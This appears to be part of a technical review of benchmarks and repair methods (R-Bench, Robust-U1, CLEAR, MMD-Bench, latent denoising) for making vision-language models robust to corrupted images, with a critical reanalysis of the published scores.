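On multiple-choice questions, both factors are 0 or 1, so a question counts towards relative robustness only if the model answers it correctly both with and without the corruption. Subtracting relative from absolute robustness therefore gives the share of questions that the model answers correctly only when the picture is corrupted. The table gives this share, calculated from the published scores, for five of the 20 models tested in 2024.

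| Model | Right on corrupted picture, % | Right on both, % | Right only on corrupted picture, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 68.5 | 9.3 |
| InternVL2 | 68.1 | 59.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.7 | 54.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.0 | 61.6 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.7 | 39.6 | 7.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo has a higher absolute score than Qwen2-VL, but Qwen2-VL is well ahead on questions answered correctly both times. Lucky guesses could explain much of that difference. The main results leave out accuracy on clean images, so the two measures don't show how much corruption lowered accuracy.

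Some of the published percentages are also probably listed under the wrong severity level. For most models, the percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 170 multiple-choice questions at low severity, 161 at middle and 164 at high. For GPT-4o and five other models, they do so only if two of the levels are swapped. GPT-4o's accuracy, listed as falling from 77.4% at the middle level to 73.9% at the high level, may therefore have risen.

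### Comparing GPT-4o with people

Li and colleagues also gave the corrupted pictures to five people and averaged their scores after removing the highest and lowest. The next table compares these averages with the scores of GPT-4o, the best model at the time, over all three tasks.

| Step | Example | GPT-4o, % | People, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Darkness | 57.8 | 62.5 | 4.7 |
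| Camera | Shaking | 57.2 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Digital conversion | Electronic noise | 61.4 | 67.5 | 6.1 |
| Compression | JPEG | 65.6 | 66.3 | 0.7 |
| Transmission | Lost blocks | 65.7 | 71.3 | 5.6 |
| Decoding | Wrong brightness | 62.0 | 70.8 | 8.8 |
| Later editing | Too much sharpening | 63.4 | 69.2 | 5.8 |

The paper concludes that the first two steps harm models far more than the other five. GPT-4o scores lowest on those two steps, but so do people, and the gap between GPT-4o and people is smaller there than on most of the other steps. The questions about the robot's pictures may simply be harder.

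A narrower group of real-world corruptions better supports the paper's conclusion. Across strong light, darkness, obstacles in the scene or on the lens, and camera shake, GPT-4o scores 53.3% and people score 62.9%, a gap of 9.6 points.

People's scores hardly changed as severity increased (67.1%, 67.0% and 67.2%), although the high level was supposed to mislead them. GPT-4o's scores fell from 64.4% to 61.5% and then 60.4%. Both answered the same questions, so the widening gap is better evidence of a severity effect than GPT-4o's decline alone. People's steady scores also suggest that most of the strongly corrupted pictures still contained enough information to answer the question.

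People scored 90.9% on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 73.5% in this comparison and 77.8% in the main results, and R-Bench does not explain why these two scores differ. On captions, people scored only 42.5%, about the same as GPT-4o, so a low caption score is weak evidence that someone could not see the picture.

### Repairing the picture before answering

*Robust-U1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to repair a corrupted picture and then answer from both versions. The model learns to make repairs in advance, unlike VQ-TTT, which adjusts a picture while the model is in use. Robust-U1 starts from BAGEL, a 7-billion-parameter model that can generate pictures as well as answer questions about them. The training has three stages.

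1. BAGEL learns to turn corrupted pictures back into the originals, using 750,000 pairs from ImageNet-C.
2. It generates several repairs of each picture, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.
3. It learns to reason in writing about the corrupted and repaired pictures together before answering.

Two rewards decide which repairs count as better in the second stage. One, called SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches in the repaired picture and the original. The other compares the CLIP vectors of the two pictures:

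reward = exp(−5 × (1 − similarity)).

A similarity of 1 gives a reward of 1, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.61. A repair that turns a bus into a lorry should therefore get a lower reward, even if most of its pixels are close to the original.

An earlier method, Robust-R1, describes the corruptions in words and estimates their strength, for example JPEG compression at 0.44 and dark illumination at 0.6. It then explains how they might affect the picture and reasons towards an answer. Tang and colleagues argue that a description can't restore lost visual detail. The table gives accuracy on R-Bench's multiple-choice questions.

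| Model | Low, % | Middle, % | High, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-U1 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| BAGEL | 71.8 | 65.8 | 57.9 |
| Robust-R1 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |

Robust-U1 answers 354 of the 495 questions correctly and BAGEL 323. The gain is three questions at low severity, 12 at middle and 16 at high, as one would expect if the repairs help. The total gain of 31 is probably more than chance. It would fall below two standard errors only if one model was right and the other wrong on more than 240 questions, and we would expect only about 215 such questions even if the two models' results were unrelated.

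The comparison with Robust-R1 is less clear. Part of Robust-U1's lead comes from its base model, BAGEL, which already beats Robust-R1 at low and middle severity without extra training. Comparing repair with description would require training the same model both ways.

Tang and colleagues emphasise the overall score, which rises from 57.7% for BAGEL to 74.0% for Robust-U1. About 70% of that increase comes from captions, where the average rises from 45.4% to 79.9%. People scored 42.5% on the same task in the original study. Unless the two teams' judges scored very differently, much of the gain in captions probably comes from wording that suits the judge's scoring, since Robust-U1 is unlikely to perceive images nearly twice as well as a person.

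### Clean accuracy and familiar corruptions

Tang and colleagues also corrupted the pictures in three ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks. They call the corruptions adversarial, although they are ordinary. Each table cell shows accuracy on clean pictures and under the strongest corruption, with the drop in brackets.

| Benchmark | BAGEL | Robust-R1 | Robust-U1 | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
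| MMMB | 81.9 → 78.5 (3.4) | 81.4 → 75.4 (6.1) | 84.8 → 83.2 (1.6) | 58.8 → 53.3 (5.5) |
| MMStar | 66.1 → 59.6 (6.5) | 56.9 → 49.5 (7.3) | 67.2 → 63.9 (3.3) | 33.0 → 29.5 (3.5) |
| RealWorldQA | 68.8 → 63.1 (5.6) | 67.7 → 63.3 (4.5) | 72.8 → 67.5 (5.4) | 43.3 → 41.4 (1.8) |

Robust-U1 loses no accuracy on clean images here. Under corruption, its accuracy drops about half as much as BAGEL's on MMMB and MMStar. On RealWorldQA, the two drops are almost equal, and nearly all of Robust-U1's advantage is already present on clean images, so it looks more like a general benefit of training than greater resistance to corruption.

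Robust CLIP instead retrains the vision encoder on adversarial perturbations. It has the smallest drop on RealWorldQA but also by far the lowest accuracy in the table. The results don't include the same model with its original encoder, so they can't show how much the retraining reduced accuracy.

Robust-U1 was probably trained on many of the corruption types it was tested on. ImageNet-C includes noise, motion blur and JPEG compression, which R-Bench also tests. The second and third training stages use data from Robust-R1, whose descriptions mention "dark illumination" and "sharpness change", both categories in R-Bench. Tang and colleagues don't report a test on types of corruption left out of training.

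Training only the reasoning raises BAGEL's overall R-Bench score from 57.7% to 62.0%, and training only the repairs raises it to 66.2%. The first stage of repair training brings the pictures much closer to the originals but raises the score by only 2 points. The paper credits reinforcement learning with a further 13 points, but that comparison also adds the reasoning stage. Without reasoning, reinforcement learning adds about 6.5 points.

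Repairing pictures slows Robust-U1 to 55 seconds per question, compared with 1.8 seconds for a standard model. A version that repairs only the pictures it identifies as corrupted takes 24.6 seconds and scores 70.8% overall.

### CLEAR and MMD-Bench

In *CLEAR*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also started from BAGEL but let the model decide whether a repair is needed. For the first stage of training, they corrupted pictures and checked whether BAGEL could still answer a question about each. If it could, the training example showed a direct answer. If it couldn't, the example showed a repair followed by an answer. This stage used about 24,000 examples, split roughly evenly between the two kinds.

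BAGEL generates images as compressed vectors, which a decoder normally turns into pixels for the vision encoder to read again. CLEAR passes the repaired image's vectors straight to the language model. The second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, can therefore adjust the repairs according to whether the final answer is right. Answer correctness accounts for 75% of the reward. Another 15% depends on the decision to repair, and the model loses points if it skips a repair and then answers wrongly. The remaining 10% is for the answer's format.

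MMD-Bench, the test built for this method, applies 16 corruptions at three severities to six benchmarks, including MMBench, MMStar and RealWorldQA. Each picture therefore has 48 corrupted versions. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- capture, such as motion blur and a dirty lens;
- transmission, such as JPEG compression and swapped blocks;
- environment, such as darkness and air turbulence;
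- later changes, such as graffiti and watermarks.

Hao and colleagues justify their new benchmark, MMD-Bench, partly by listing R-Bench as having no clean pictures and only one severity level. In fact, R-Bench has a clean version of every picture and three severity levels. Their stronger argument is that each MMD-Bench picture appears at every level, so a drop in scores can't come from a change of questions. The average scores are as follows.

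| Model | Clean, % | Highest severity, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 66.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| CLEAR, first stage only | 69.3 | 63.0 | 6.3 |
| CLEAR, both stages | 70.3 | 65.0 | 5.3 |

CLEAR gains 5.4 accuracy points at the highest severity, but it also gains 3.4 points on clean images, so only 2 points come from a smaller drop under corruption. The model repairs few images that don't need it. It makes a repair for 5.2% of questions at low severity, 12.2% at middle severity and 36.4% at high severity.

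To test whether the repairs themselves matter, Hao and colleagues kept the rest of the procedure but replaced the repaired vectors with vectors of the corrupted picture. The average at the highest severity fell from 65.0% to 62.1%. Since the model repairs only about a third of the pictures, the drop is roughly 8 points on the questions affected. Some of the loss may come from giving the model vectors unlike those it was trained to receive at that point, but the result is good evidence that the repairs contribute.

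CLEAR's training data overlaps with its tests more than Robust-U1's does. CLEAR was trained on the same 16 corruptions, at the same three severities, that MMD-Bench uses. Its largest gain for any one corruption, 7.2 points under motion blur, was therefore on a kind of damage it had been trained to repair. R-Bench is a more independent test, but nine of the 16 corruptions also appear there under nearly the same names.

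### The two methods on the same questions

CLEAR's scores on R-Bench correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 495, apart from a small rounding error for BAGEL, so they probably cover only the multiple-choice part. This allows a rough comparison with Robust-U1.

| Method | Right answers of 495 | BAGEL in the same study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-U1 | 354 | 323 | 31 |
| CLEAR | 332 | 305 | 27 |
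| Separate restoration program, then BAGEL | 322 | 305 | 17 |

The two methods improve on BAGEL by similar amounts. But the two teams' scores for BAGEL, on what appear to be the same questions, differ by 18 right answers. Differences in prompts or in how the software reads answers could explain this. The difference between the BAGEL scores is more than half as large as either method's gain, so Robust-U1's higher total doesn't show that it is the better method.

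The third row shows a simpler alternative, in which Hao and colleagues ran the pictures through an existing restoration program and gave the results to BAGEL without retraining it. This produced 17 of the 27 extra right answers. CLEAR answered 10 more questions correctly than this set-up, a lead that would exceed two standard errors only if the two disagreed on fewer than 25 of the 495 questions. Two systems this different would probably disagree more often.

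Tang and colleagues found restoration programs much less useful, with a best overall score of 55.1%. They fed the restored images to a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the comparison with Robust-U1 mixes the effect of the repair with that of the model.

### Can a repair invent the answer?

Tang and colleagues note that a generator repairing an image can replace an unreadable number plate with a sharp but false one, turn a blurred circle into a face, or change a red car to blue. To measure the harm, they compared answers based on the repaired image with answers based on the clean original. Robust-U1's repairs turned a right answer into a wrong one in 4.1% of cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 0.8%. BAGEL's own repairs turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.6% of cases.

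The 4.1% includes two problems, because a repair may have invented a misleading detail or failed to restore a detail that the corruption had destroyed. Counting the questions that the model gets right from the corrupted picture but wrong from the repaired one would come closer to measuring how often repairs invent misleading details.

In a survey, 25 people judged Robust-U1's repairs more faithful than BAGEL's in 92.3% of comparisons. But they saw only the corrupted picture and the two repairs, not the original, so they couldn't tell whether a newly legible number was correct.

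Another risk is that CLEAR's training teaches the model to report newly visible details whether or not its own repair contains them. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning, including the descriptions of what the repair revealed. It wrote these with access to the clean picture and the right answer, before CLEAR had made any repair. Reinforcement learning should discourage such reports when they lead to wrong answers, but not when the answer happens to be right.

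Hao and colleagues describe one failure in which the question asked for the brand of a laptop in a heavily compressed picture. After the repair, the model wrote that the logo was still unclear and might be Dell or HP, then answered "Dell". The correct answer was HP. They also report that reinforcement learning made the repairs look sharper and more natural, but their measures don't compare a repair with the original, so a sharp but invented logo could score well.

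### Do the gains survive reordered options?

MMBench is the only part of these tests for which either team describes rotating the answer options. At the highest severity in MMD-Bench, CLEAR scores 72.5% on MMBench and BAGEL scores 67.9%. Because the options are rotated, a preference for one letter or position is unlikely to explain the gain. Training BAGEL to reason in writing without repairing the images lowered its score to 63.6%.

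The R-Bench gains are less certain in this respect. R-Bench keeps its answer options in one order, and some questions have only two or three options, which makes guessing easier. Fine-tuning can also change which letter a model picks when it is unsure. Neither team reports how often each letter was chosen or was correct, or combines its method with PriDe or another correction for option bias.

### Training on damaged features

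Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, avoid repairing pictures altogether. During training, they damage the visual tokens on their way into the language model. For some of the patches that stand out most, they mix the token z with random noise ε:

damaged token = (1 − τ)z + τε,

where τ is a random strength. They replace some less prominent tokens completely with a placeholder. A small added network then reads one of the language model's middle layers and tries to recover the vision encoder's original description of each damaged patch.

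The main training error is the squared distance between the recovered and original vectors, after scaling both to length 1. This equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so a similarity of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2. Two other terms keep different patches distinguishable and preserve their similarities to one another.

The vision encoder stays frozen, so any improvement has to come from the connecting network and the language model, which learn to make better use of the encoder's output.

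The noise and the added network are used only during training, so answering takes no longer than before. The model also doesn't produce a repaired picture, which could contain a false number plate, but it can still guess wrongly.

Parikh and colleagues tested the method on three open models and 18 benchmarks. They report better results on clean images, as well as higher accuracy and smaller drops under moderate and severe noise, blur, weather and digital corruption. The method corrupts tokens rather than images during training, so its training resembled these test corruptions less than Robust-U1's training resembled ImageNet-C.

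### Compressed models on small devices

Extra computing time matters most on phones, cameras and other edge devices, which run models on the device itself with little memory. Robust-U1 needs up to 33 gigabytes of memory for its repairs alone. Erol's blur test comes from a March 2026 study of models meant for such devices. In that test, a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M made equally few mistakes.

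With three mistakes in 100, the 95% confidence interval for a model's true error rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%, so one model could be several times as fragile as the other. Using only questions that both models get right on clean pictures also favours easy questions, and it means that blur can only lower the score, because there are no wrong answers for a lucky guess to correct.

The two models differ in size and design as well as compression, so the result can't show how compression affects robustness. Testing that would require running the same model with and without compression on the same blurred pictures, ideally at several blur strengths and with harder questions.
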